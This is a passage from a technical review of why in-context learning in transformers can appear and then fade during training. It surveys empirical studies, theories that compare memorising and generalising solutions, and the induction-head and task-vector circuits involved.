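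*From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports a late improvement in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. On a test of in-context learning, the model ranked the correct form first in 53 per cent of prompts at the end of the first stage of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens. The released model, which did so in 69 per cent, averages the weights from three runs of a second stage that used different data. In the one run with public checkpoints, the score rose to 64 per cent within 5 billion tokens and then mostly stayed between 63 and 68 per cent, with one dip to 55. Because the data changed, these results cannot show what would have happened if the first stage had continued.

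*ICLEval* (2024) found that three other open models, TinyLlama-1.1B, Baichuan2-7B and Amber-7B, also acquired in-context learning early. One of the abilities it measured fluctuated several times afterwards, which the paper attributes to difficulty telling similar strings apart. Because of such fluctuations, a lower score at one or two late checkpoints may not indicate a lasting decline.

#### Tasks that get worse during pretraining

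Some abilities decline within a single pretraining run. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) tested the Pythia models on twelve multiple-choice tasks and found clear evidence that performance on five of them got worse with more training, and weaker evidence for up to three more. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes similar tests on Anthropic's language models. Performance rose and then fell on many tasks, especially in larger models. On one task, the largest model got worse, then better, then worse again in the same run.

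These declines in language models are real, but the Pythia tests used only tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, so we can't use the five-out-of-twelve figure to estimate how common such declines are.

The causes may also differ. Performance fell on Pattern Match Suppression, a task in which the model has to break a repeating pattern when instructed to. A model that gets better at continuing patterns could easily do worse on this task. Its score would then fall because one form of in-context learning had grown stronger, which is almost the opposite of what Singh and colleagues observed.

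### Fine-tuning runs that peak early

The clearest declines in language models come from fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tracked LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers.

Their main task was a card game. The model receives four cards and has to combine their numbers into an expression that equals 24. With 5, 4, 10 and 7, for instance, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 works. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test.

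The LLaMA model's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, and Qwen's peaked at checkpoint 120 of 800. Both peaked within the first 15 per cent of their runs. Jin and colleagues describe the LLaMA run in most detail. After the peak, the model's loss on new hands under the original rule kept falling and its accuracy on them kept rising, so its decline under the new rule was not ordinary overfitting. The model had mastered the answer format by checkpoint 50, so the researchers credited its later gains to better arithmetic.

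Jin and colleagues also found early peaks on a navigation task and a matrix problem. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes the same pattern. In one example, OOD accuracy peaked about 20 per cent of the way through fine-tuning. OOD loss then rose almost linearly and ended higher than it had started.

The curve resembles that of He and colleagues' six-block models in modular arithmetic, but those models began with random weights and learned from hundreds of rules. The card-playing models had already learned arithmetic in pretraining and were then fine-tuned on a single rule, so fine-tuning never rewarded them for adapting to a new one. Their decline may involve both losing something they learned during fine-tuning and forgetting older skills.

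In a broader test, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on Open-R1, a public dataset of mathematical reasoning, and measured performance on six benchmarks outside mathematics. The table compares the checkpoint that had the best average on these benchmarks with the final checkpoint.

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B, best | Qwen-2.5-7B, end | Qwen-2.5-3B, best | Qwen-2.5-3B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
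| GPQA (science) | 33.93 | 32.80 | 27.01 | 30.58 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 27.65 | 26.42 | 18.27 | 19.26 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 67.14 | 65.71 | 52.86 | 45.71 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.37 | 52.13 | 54.16 | 47.32 |
| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 65.90 | 59.60 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding false beliefs) | 66.96 | 59.50 | 59.94 | 49.42 |
| Average | 55.26 | 51.11 | 46.36 | 41.98 |

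Over the same period, the average score on mathematical benchmarks rose from 59.68 to 62.47 in the larger model and from 48.45 to 51.04 in the smaller one.

IFEval and TruthfulQA account for about two thirds of the larger model's decline, while its scores on the three tests of academic knowledge each fell by less than 1.5 points. The smaller model improved on two of those three. Following instructions is a general habit that fine-tuning on long mathematical answers could easily disturb, so these results look more like forgetting than the loss of a method for solving new problems.

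The comparison also uses oracle stopping, meaning the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks they reported. If scores vary randomly between checkpoints, the highest will partly reflect luck, and the later fall will look larger than it is. But both models fell by more than seven points on TruthfulQA, which is probably too much to explain this way.

### Harm that appears only after further training

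Long pretraining can also do harm that appears only when the model is trained on something else. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, call this catastrophic overtraining. They found it in pretrained models of several sizes and architectures, both after fine-tuning and after simple changes to the weights. Their theoretical analysis implies that the harm is worst when the fine-tuning task poorly matches pretraining, and that it may then be unavoidable even if the fine-tuning is restrained. They leave open how much the harm depends on the optimiser, the pretraining data and the training objective.

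This differs from the transience described so far because a model can become harder to fine-tune without getting worse at any task it can already do. Testing pretraining checkpoints without fine-tuning them could therefore miss the problem. The best checkpoint for fine-tuning may also differ from the best one for solving new tasks from a prompt.

*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports a rise and fall in a related ability, learning new facts through further training. OLMo-1B's ability improved until roughly step 118,000, about 15 per cent through the training data, and then declined. The paper also tested Pythia-1.4B, which trained on only about a tenth as many tokens and finished before the equivalent point. Anyone who looked only at Pythia would have missed the decline, much as Chan and colleagues missed the fading of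 in-context learning.

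## Why does training first find the general solution and then leave it?

A model that trains on a fixed set of tasks can lower its loss by learning which tasks are in the set, so it isn't surprising that a long run can end in a memorising solution. It is harder to explain why a general solution appears first, since the model never trains on a new task. In most explanations, the general solution appears first because it is simpler, meaning that it is easier to learn or needs less of the network, while the more accurate memorising solution takes longer to develop. Researchers define "simple" differently, so they make different predictions about when the ability to solve new tasks fades. They have tested these ideas mainly on linear regression, which is easier to analyse than modular arithmetic.

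### How much memorising saves in modular arithmetic

We can use the arithmetic task to estimate how much a model can gain by memorising. Suppose the training set contains 256 of the 841 rules modulo 29. An ideal general predictor treats all 841 rules as possible, while an ideal memorising predictor considers only the 256 in the training set.

One worked example leaves 29 of the 841 rules possible, but only about 256/29, or roughly nine, of the training rules. Unless the next question is a multiple of that example, the general predictor's loss is therefore ln 29, or 3.37 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and the memorising predictor's is about 2.18 nats. The saving is

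ln 29 − ln(256/29) = ln(841/256) = 1.19 nats

For a modulus p and T training rules, the saving is ln(p²/T). With p = 29, it falls to 0.50 nats with 512 rules and to zero with all 841.

Both predictors can determine the rule from two independent examples, so memorising has almost no advantage later in the prompt. Averaged over the 32 answers in a full prompt, memorising lowers the loss by about 0.04 nats per answer with 256 rules and 0.016 with 512, while the general predictor's average loss is about 0.21 nats per answer. This benefit is fairly small, which may be one reason why its effect appears late in training.

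On a held-out rule, the memorising predictor fails at the same point in the prompt, after the first example. About nine stored rules fit that example, but none of them gives the right answer to the next question unless that question is a multiple of the example. On any other question, the predictor gives the right answer zero probability, so its loss is infinite. A real network gives every answer some probability, so its loss would be large but finite. This matches the surge in loss after one example that He and colleagues saw in their six-block models with 256 training rules.

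These figures are illustrative and were not measured on a trained model. A real network only approximates an ideal predictor. The training rules used by He and colleagues also formed rectangles in the table of coefficients, so the number of rules that fit an example would vary more than if the rules had been selected at random.

### The two optimal predictors for linear regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) studies linear regression, for which both ideal predictors have exact formulas. Each task is a vector w of eight numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A prompt has up to 16 examples, each with an input x and an answer y = w·x plus random noise. The model predicts each answer from the examples before it, and the loss is the squared error. Training uses a fixed set of T vectors, while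 the test for new tasks draws fresh vectors from the Gaussian.

For the training set, the best possible predictor estimates w as a weighted average of the T training vectors:

ŵ = Σ cₜwₜ / Σ cₜ, where cₜ = exp(−Eₜ / 2σ²)

Eₜ is the sum of training vector wₜ's squared errors on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A vector that fits the examples well gets a large weight. The resulting weighted average is the memorising solution, which papers usually call dMMSE, for "discrete minimum mean squared error".

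For fresh vectors from the Gaussian, the best predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs, y lists the answers, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression, the general solution, finds the vector that best fits the examples, with a slight pull towards zero. Its formula contains no training vectors, so it works equally well for tasks that were never in the training set.

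A one-dimensional case shows how the two differ. Suppose the training set contains only the slopes 1 and −1, every input is either 1 or −1, and σ² is 0.25. If the noise in the examples happens to be zero, the predictors estimate the following slopes:

| True slope | Examples in prompt | Weighted average | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (in training) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
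| 0.4 (held out) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 (held out) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

On the training slope, memorising helps a lot after one example and very little after ten, much as in the arithmetic task. On the held-out slope, extra examples make the weighted average worse, because they put more of its weight on a slope of 1.

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-block transformers for 500,000 steps and compared their predictions with both formulas. Models with up to about 64 training tasks behaved like the weighted average. With more tasks, the models moved towards ridge regression. They did much better than the weighted average would have on new tasks, but had a higher loss on the training tasks.

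With the number of tasks held fixed, more training data brought the models closer to the weighted average below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. For a smaller four-block model, the threshold was about 2,900 tasks.

### The rise and fall in linear regression

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked models through training on the same problem, in-context linear regression. They trained one two-block transformer with 2.65 million parameters for each number of tasks. All the models started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps.

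With 16 to 128 training tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards the level of ridge regression and then rose to the level of the weighted average. With 182 or 256 tasks it rose only part of the way, and with 362 or more it reached the ridge regression level and stayed there. As in He and colleagues' six-block models, generalisation was transient in a middle range of task numbers. Carroll and colleagues did not use weight decay, which was part of the arithmetic experiment, so the decline does not require it.

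The best checkpoint for new tasks came at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64, 14,700 with 128 and 29,700 with 256, all within the first fifth of the run.

The researchers also compared the models' predictions on a training task that all the models shared, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. One of the two main directions roughly separated ridge regression from the weighted average. Models trained on few tasks moved straight towards the weighted average. As the number of tasks grew, the models' paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning back. Such analysis can produce similar curves from random drift, and the two directions accounted for only 27.5 per cent of the variation. Carroll and colleagues therefore trusted the bend only because the loss on new tasks began to rise at the same time.

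### The general solution as an unfinished memorising solution

Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the general solution is approximately what a model has learned partway to the memorising solution, so the model does not have to switch methods.

The theory was developed for kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs under a fixed measure of similarity. Here each input is a whole prompt. Unlike a transformer, kernel regression cannot learn new internal features, so we can calculate what it will learn and in what order.

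First, kernel regression approaches the memorising solution as the amount of data grows, because that solution has the lowest possible error on the training distribution.

Second, it learns the parts of that solution in a fixed order. A sum of polynomial terms can approximate any such function, and the kernels that Turnbull and Simon studied learn low-degree terms first. A term's degree is the number of quantities from the prompt that it multiplies together.

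Third, the early terms happen to be useful for new tasks. The degree-1 term applies the average of the training tasks to the new input. The main degree-3 term multiplies each example's input by its answer, adds up the results and applies the total to the new input. With many examples whose inputs are spread evenly in all directions, that total is approximately proportional to the task vector, whether or not the task was in training. Ridge regression reduces to almost the same calculation under these conditions.

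Fourth, the main later terms depend on the higher cumulants of the training tasks. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth, kurtosis, compares the tails with those of a Gaussian. A Gaussian's cumulants beyond the second are zero, so these later terms have no role in the general solution. But any finite sample from a Gaussian has small irregularities in its higher cumulants, and a model that learns them gets better at the training tasks and worse at new ones.

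The example with slopes 1 and −1 makes this more concrete. Let S be the sum of x × y over the examples in the prompt. The weighted average then simplifies to

ŵ = tanh(S / σ²)

which is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. With ten examples, training prompts give values of S near 10 or −10. The straight line that best fits these training data is S/10.25, which is exactly the ridge regression formula for ten such inputs. A model that has learned only the straight line can therefore estimate slopes it has never seen. With a held-out slope of 0.4, S is 4, and the line gives 0.39. As the model learns the bend in the curve, its estimate moves towards 1.

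The slopes 1 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, like a standard Gaussian. The first cumulant that differs is the fourth, which is −2 for the two slopes and 0 for the Gaussian. This example only illustrates the argument, because Turnbull and Simon found that their learning-curve formulas fail when tasks have a single dimension.

#### Tests without feature learning

Turnbull and Simon's calculations for kernel regression predict the full rise and fall, but they could not run kernel experiments with enough data to reach the decline. They therefore turned to random-feature networks, which have two layers. The first keeps its random starting weights, and only the second is trained.

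The main run used eight training tasks in four dimensions, with five examples in each prompt. The error on new tasks fell below that of the memorising solution after roughly 100,000 to a million prompts and was lowest when the network had fully learned the degree-3 term. After about 10 million prompts, the network began to learn a degree-5 term and the error rose again. Repeated examples cannot explain this rise, because every training step used new prompts. Competition between circuits cannot explain it either, because these networks have no attention heads and cannot form new features.

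The number of tasks may also matter less than it seems. In another run, Turnbull and Simon chose only four training tasks in three dimensions, with a mean of zero and equal spread in every direction. The network learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and did not start to memorise within about 800 million prompts. In this theory, more tasks usually help because a larger random sample looks more like a Gaussian, but a small, carefully chosen set can have the same effect. This was a single run with very long prompts of 96 examples, and the theory still predicts that the network would eventually memorise the tasks.

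#### A test with 12-block transformers

Transformers do learn features, so Turnbull and Simon tested whether the same statistics affect them. They trained 12-block models on 256 tasks in eight dimensions, with 16 examples per prompt, for 300,000 steps. They adjusted every set of tasks to have a mean of zero and equal spread in all directions, then compared three versions:

- an ordinary random sample, with whatever higher cumulants it happened to have
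- a symmetric set, in which every task vector w was paired with −w, with the fourth cumulant reduced to 30 per cent of its original value
- a symmetric set with a fourth cumulant of almost zero

All the models initially approached ridge regression. Those trained on the ordinary sample were the first to begin memorising. Those trained on the sample with a reduced fourth cumulant began later, and those trained on the sample with almost no fourth cumulant continued to generalise until the end of training.

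This is the most direct evidence for the theory in transformers, because the researchers changed the supposed cause while keeping the number of tasks fixed. The ordinary sample also had a third cumulant, which symmetry removes from the other two sets, so either the third or the fourth cumulant could explain why memorising began earlier with that sample. The comparison between the two symmetric sets is cleaner, but the researchers also reduced the sixth cumulant when they constructed these sets, so the fourth may not be the only difference.

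The theory's description of the general solution is also only approximate for prompts of this length. With L examples in d dimensions, the degree-3 term recovers on average a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of a new task vector. This fraction is 96 per cent in the four-task run but only 64 per cent in the transformer experiment. A degree-5 term could add about 21 percentage points to the 64 per cent if the training tasks have no third cumulant. Turnbull and Simon suspect that transformers often learn this term earlier than a kernel would, but they have not shown it.

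Their analysis covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and they checked part of their method numerically but did not prove it in general. They expect other kinds of in-context learning to follow the same pattern but do not try to show this.

### Loss against complexity

Another explanation is that the general solution is simpler than the memorising one but has a higher loss. Training gradually puts more weight on accuracy, so the model moves from the general solution to the memorising one.

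Carroll and colleagues took this idea from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can give the same output. Imagine a Bayesian learner that updates its belief in each solution as it sees more data. After n samples, it approximately prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures a solution's complexity. It is low if many small changes to the weights barely change the loss, and high if the weights must be set precisely.

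The first part of the formula grows in proportion to n and the second only with its logarithm, so a simpler solution can be preferred when there are few samples and a more accurate one when there are many. As an invented example, suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises λ by 50. The learner then switches to memorising after about 55,000 samples. If memorising lowers the loss by only 0.005, the learner switches after about 117,000.

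For linear regression, Carroll and colleagues expected the result to depend on the number of tasks. With very few tasks, the memorising solution should be simpler and more accurate, so a model should learn it directly. With more tasks, memorising them should require a higher λ and lower the loss by less. The model should then learn ridge regression first and take longer to leave it.

Their measurements partly support this. In fully trained models that memorised their tasks, the estimated λ rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the rise and fall began. But it levelled off above 32 tasks, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest these models may not have fully learned the memorising solution.

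Estimates of λ during training were also mixed. For some of the smaller task sets that showed transience, λ jumped at about the time the loss on new tasks was lowest, as expected if a more complex solution was taking over. Larger sets showed no clear jump, though a fall in complexity across all the models at around that time may have hidden it. The argument also has a broader gap, because transformers learn by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Carroll and colleagues present the formula as a qualitative guide and do not use it to predict when a model will switch.

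#### A formula that predicts the timing

Wurgaft and colleagues built a similar account that does make numerical predictions. They treat a model's output as a mixture of the memorising and general predictors. The mixture depends on a quantity η, which is the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising:

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The last term is the memorising predictor's extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data with standard software and taking the smallest file size. To get the last term, they raised each size to the power β, took the difference and multiplied it by ln 2. The memorising predictor's data include all the training tasks, so its file grows as tasks are added. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to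 the behaviour of trained transformers.

The weight on the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + e^−η). Early in training N is small, the complexity term dominates and the model behaves like the general predictor. As N grows, the first term catches up. The two predictors have equal weight when η is zero, which happens at

N* = (ΔK^β / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

The exponent makes the timing sensitive to the number of tasks. In the arithmetic illustration, going from 256 to 512 training rules cut the saving from memorising by a factor of 2.4. If α were 0.5, that change alone would delay the switch almost sixfold, and having to store more rules would delay it further. This value of α is invented, and nobody has fitted the formula to He and colleagues' models, but the example shows how a modest change in the training set could move the decline beyond the end of a run.

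Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task and the urn problem described earlier. For each, they fitted the three numbers using some combinations of training time and task count, then predicted the model's outputs for other combinations. They repeated this with different model widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions, which gave 72 sets of results. The average R² for linear regression was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. The average rank correlation for the urn problem was also 0.97, and for classification the predictions agreed with the model's outputs 92 per cent of the time.

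These are very good fits for a formula with so few adjustable numbers, but the researchers fitted and tested it on prompts from the training tasks, and they say they have not yet extended it to new tasks. A model that handles familiar tasks as a general predictor would will probably solve new ones too, but the fits do not show that directly.

The other weak point is the measure of complexity, because the size of a compressed file may have little to do with how hard it is for a transformer to learn a solution. Wurgaft and colleagues call their simple link between the two a crucial limitation. The link also changed with the model. Models with wider MLPs had a lower fitted β, meaning a smaller penalty for complexity, and memorising took over more easily in them. The formula describes this change through β but does not explain why it happens.

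### Does generalisation last if there are enough tasks?

Raventós and colleagues found that above a threshold number of training tasks, models moved closer to ridge regression as training data increased. This suggests that a large but finite number of tasks can make generalisation permanent. The theories, however, imply that having more tasks only delays the decline, because a network that can memorise the tasks always gets a slightly lower training loss by doing so.

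Wurgaft and colleagues report some evidence for a delay in the urn problem, where models trained on many tasks continued to drift slowly towards the memorising predictor. They say this contradicts Raventós and colleagues' claim, although they observed the drift in a different task. Their formula also allows generalisation to be permanent in practice, because N* becomes very large when the two predictors have almost the same loss.

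Carroll and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with their own theory. Their models with 362 or more tasks never left ridge regression, although the theory predicts that they eventually should. The researchers considered several explanations:

- The network may be too small to store that many tasks accurately enough to benefit.
- The runs may have been too short. But the model with 362 tasks reached its lowest loss on new tasks at step 28,300 and then trained for more than 120,000 further steps without leaving ridge regression.
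- The network may lose some of its ability to change as training goes on.
- Gradient descent may simply not follow the Bayesian pattern.

They reached no firm conclusion. He and colleagues' six-block models with 512 rules could still solve held-out rules when training ended at 200,000 steps, but if more tasks only delay the decline, those models might also have begun to fail in a longer run.

### When the decline begins and when it is complete

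The theories and experiments also seem to differ on how quickly the timing changes as tasks are added. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that N* grows faster than the number of tasks. Their models mostly matched that prediction in the urn problem, although the last two measured times did not fit it well. In Raventós and colleagues' four-block models, the step at which predictions were closest to ridge regression grew only as T^0.47 up to about 1,000 tasks, so doubling the number of tasks delayed that step by less than 40 per cent. Carroll and colleagues' result falls between these two, as 16 times as many tasks made the best checkpoint come about 12 times later.

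However, these measurements mark different events. N* is the halfway point between the two predictors, while the other figures mark when the model was closest to the general solution or best at new tasks. A model trained on many tasks could begin to drift fairly early and then take a very long time to reach the halfway point. Early stopping depends on when the decline starts, and none of the theories provides a tested formula for that in transformers.

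### Same number of tasks, different outcome

Turnbull and Simon's transformer experiment distinguishes between the theories more clearly. The model memorised the symmetric training sets later than the ordinary one, or not at all. A calculation based on compressed file size would predict that it memorises them at about the same time or sooner. All three sets had 256 tasks, so the memorising predictor should gain a similar amount in each. The symmetric sets should also be no harder to store, and might be easier, because half of their vectors are the negatives of the other half and could be compressed.

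This seriously challenges the use of file size as a measure of complexity, but not the broader idea of a trade-off. A solution that depends on fifth-order and higher statistics could be more complex for a transformer even if its list of tasks fits in a smaller file. Measuring λ for models trained on the different sets could test this. Nobody appears to have fitted Wurgaft and colleagues' formula to these runs, so the conflict is still an inference from how the formula works.

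### What carries over to modular arithmetic

It is not obvious how to apply Turnbull and Simon's theory to He and colleagues' task. Numbers modulo 29 wrap round, so a mean or fourth cumulant of the coefficients has no clear meaning. The task also has no obvious equivalent of the straight line that almost solves Turnbull and Simon's problem, because a network that gets modular arithmetic almost right usually gives a wrong answer. The general idea could still hold if some other measure determines which parts of the solution a transformer learns first, but someone would have to identify that measure.

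The trade-off between loss and complexity is easier to apply here. Adding training rules makes a list of them longer but doesn't lengthen a method such as Modular Regression, and the gain from the list shrinks as ln(p²/T). Both changes favour the general solution, which is consistent with generalisation lasting at 512 training rules.

The early part of training fits this explanation less well. He and colleagues describe the model as first learning to solve its training tasks and later, if there are enough of them, combining what it has learned into a general solution. If so, the model learns some specific rules before the general solution as well as after it. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula does not cover this earlier stage, because it applies only once the model's behaviour lies between the two ideal predictors.

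## How does one internal mechanism replace another?

Theories based on the statistics or complexity of the two solutions predict which one a network's output will resemble, but they don't identify which parts of the network change when one replaces the other. Researchers have looked for those parts in small transformers trained on tasks simple enough to trace. In several of these models, the ability to solve new tasks depends on a circuit called an induction head.

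### How an induction head works

An induction head finds earlier places in the prompt where the current token occurred and predicts whatever followed it there. Consider this sequence of digits:

2, 5, 2, 7, 4, 2, 5, 9, 2, ?

The current token is 2. It has occurred three times before, followed by 5, 7 and 5, so the best guess is 5.

Attention can easily find the earlier 2s, but the useful tokens are one position further on. The circuit gets to them with two attention layers:

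1. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies that token into a separate part of its own representation. The position that holds 7 now also records that a 2 came before it.
2. In the second layer, the last position searches for positions whose recorded previous token is 2. It finds those that hold 5, 7 and 5.
3. The last position averages the tokens it has found, which gives 5 a weight of two thirds and 7 a weight of one third.

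Three matches are too few for these fractions to be reliable estimates of the probabilities. If every set of probabilities was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate comes from adding 1 to the count for each of the ten digits. This gives 3/13 for 5, 2/13 for 7 and 1/13 for each of the others. An MLP after the second attention layer can make this correction.

The circuit stores no facts about which digits tend to follow which, so it works on sequences from any source. The model does much the same thing when it reads a label from the prompt in the handwritten-character task. It finds the matching character and copies the label that follows it.

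### Four phases in transformers trained on Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced how an induction head forms and how another circuit can replace it. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, so a 10 × 10 table of probabilities defines it.

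The researchers drew K such tables at random and trained two-block transformers of width 64 on sequences of up to 256 states from those K chains. They tested the models on new chains drawn from the same distribution. In their main experiment, K ranged from 8 to 1,024 and training ran for a million steps.

At almost every point in training, a model's output was close to that of one of four ideal predictors. Park, Lubana and colleagues described these four phases in 2024, and Gibson and colleagues later looked for the circuits behind them.

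| Phase | Information taken from the sequence | Method of prediction | Result on new chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | Repeat those frequencies | Rough, because it ignores the current state |
| 2-Gen | Which states follow which | Use what followed the current state earlier | The best possible without prior knowledge of the chain |
| 1-Mem | How often each state occurs | Identify a training chain and use its stored table | Poor |
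| 2-Mem | Which states follow which | Identify a training chain and use its stored table | Poor |

2-Gen is the generalising solution, and 2-Mem is the memorising one. 2-Mem has a lower training loss because recognising one of K known chains takes less data than estimating a whole transition table. With 128 chains, an ideal 2-Mem predictor is close to its best after about 100 states, whereas 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to become comparable.

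All the models began with 1-Gen. Models trained on few chains moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, and never learned to predict new chains well. Those trained on more chains switched abruptly to 2-Gen. With an intermediate number of chains, the models later drifted from 2-Gen to 2-Mem, so their generalisation was transient, as it was for He and colleagues' six-block models with 256 rules.

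The jump to 2-Gen is abrupt because an induction head needs both of its layers. The first layer copies the previous state, the second does the matching, and neither step is useful without the other. Gibson and colleagues studied this problem in a simplified transformer whose two main quantities are δ, the strength of attention to the previous state, and β, the strength of matching.

The researchers found that training does not stall when both quantities are zero, because two small statistical biases push them upwards. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state in the first layer slightly reduces the loss. The quantities grow slowly until attention becomes selective, and then the loss falls sharply.

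To test this explanation, the researchers resampled the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removed the bias that acts directly on δ. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. The theory was less successful at predicting how the time to the jump depends on sequence length, because its formula failed with the type of position encoding used in their main transformer.

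### The circuit that recognises a stored chain

To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues cut the connections between parts of the network one at a time, replacing the signal each connection carried with its average over many sequences. They kept the connections whose removal changed the output most and checked that this reduced network could reproduce most of the full network's performance on its own.

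In 2-Gen, this procedure revealed an induction head, though much of its information passed through the first MLP, which the standard version doesn't need. In 2-Mem, it revealed a different circuit, with an encoder, a pooling step and a decoder:

1. The first attention layer copies the previous state, as it does in an induction head. The first MLP then encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a list of numbers, λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
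2. The second attention layer spreads its attention across the whole sequence and averages these codes: φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ).
3. The second MLP combines φ with the current state and produces the probabilities for the next state.

The average φ, which the researchers call a task vector, identifies the chain. This requires a non-linear encoding. Suppose one sequence repeats A, B and another repeats A, A, B, B. Both contain A half the time. If the code for a pair were the sum of one code for its first state and another for its second, both sequences would have the same average. An MLP can give each pair its own code, so the averages differ.

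The strongest evidence for the task vector comes from patching, which means copying an internal signal from one run of a model into another. The output of a trained model's second attention layer was copied from a run on a sequence from chain A into a run on a sequence from chain B, replacing that layer's output there. The model then predicted the next state using chain A's table, but still started from the current state of the chain B sequence. This shows that the averaged signal determines which table the model uses, and that information about the current state reaches the prediction by another route.

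Other measurements support the same conclusion, although the evidence is correlational. During training, task vectors from different chains separated into distinct clusters, and the information they carried about the chain's identity rose towards its maximum of log₂ K bits.

An induction head and the recognition circuit therefore share their first step. The main change is in the second attention layer, which selects a few matching positions in 2-Gen but averages over all of them in 2-Mem.

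Gibson and colleagues traced the two circuits in different models. They found the induction head in a model trained on 1,024 chains and the recognition circuit in one trained on 32, too few for an induction head to form. In models trained on 64 and 128 chains, they had to include many more connections to reproduce 2-Mem. Patching still worked, so these models probably use a task vector too, but the map of the circuit that replaces the induction head is less complete than the map for 32 chains. This gap is significant because 128 chains is within the range where generalisation is transient.

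### Which circuit forms first

Gibson and colleagues use K₁* for the smallest number of chains at which an induction head forms, and estimate it at about 94. Near this threshold, the outcome is nearly all or nothing. They trained 64 models on 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some formed an induction head early, and the rest still had none after 50,000 steps.

Their explanation is a race. Above the threshold, an induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer as chains are added. The researchers illustrate the effect with a model that mixes the predictions of two circuits, a and b:

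prediction = θpₐ + (1 − θ)p_b

Training increases θ, the weight on circuit a, if a gives the correct state a higher probability than circuit b does. It also scales the updates to a by θ and those to b by 1 − θ. If θ changes faster than the circuits do, one circuit's small early lead grows and the other stops learning, even if it would eventually have made better predictions.

Two interventions tested this explanation. One cut the learning signal for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size, which slowed the formation of the induction head and roughly doubled K₁*. The other gave the second MLP the identity of the true chain, which sped up memorising. K₁* then rose about tenfold, which would put it at more than 900 chains.

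These results are good evidence for a race between the circuits. The researchers checked that each change affected mainly the intended circuit. Slowing the induction head also left the network's architecture and immediate predictions unchanged, so a limit on storage can't explain why the threshold moved. But the experiments only concern which circuit the model comes to rely on early in training. They don't explain why a model that already relies on an induction head would later stop using it.

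### An earlier theory of the race

The idea of a race came from *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024), which derived equations for the race in a simpler task. Each of K random items had a label of +1 or −1. Each prompt contained N = 100 labelled items and an unlabelled copy of one of them. The model could either memorise all K labels or find the matching item in the prompt. The test of in-context learning used new items with new labels.

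Their transformer had one attention layer followed by an MLP. Each token contained both an item and its label, so the model could match the item and read the label in a single attention step, without an induction head. It learned to do this only when K was above roughly 10,000.

Nguyen and Reddy simplified the model by assuming that the MLP does all the memorising, the attention layer does all the in-context learning, and their outputs add up. In this version, attention depends on two numbers: β, which controls how selectively it matches items, and w, which controls how strongly the matched label affects the answer. Early in training, they change according to

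dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)we^β

Both c₁ and c₂ depend on how much the MLP has memorised. c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, which starts at about one half and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises. Since c₁ multiplies both equations, memorising gradually shuts down in-context learning. At this stage, attention contributes too little to slow the MLP in return.

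The attention layer wins if it can form before the MLP has memorised the labels, that is, if

N√(2π)e^(−β₀) < 2∫c₁dt

where β₀ is the starting value of β and the integral covers the whole of training. If the MLP has too little capacity to memorise everything, the integral is infinite and in-context learning always appears eventually. Nguyen and Reddy measured c₁ in separate MLPs with between 500 and 50,000 items and found that the integral was finite. These networks could therefore store the labels, and the outcome depended on speed.

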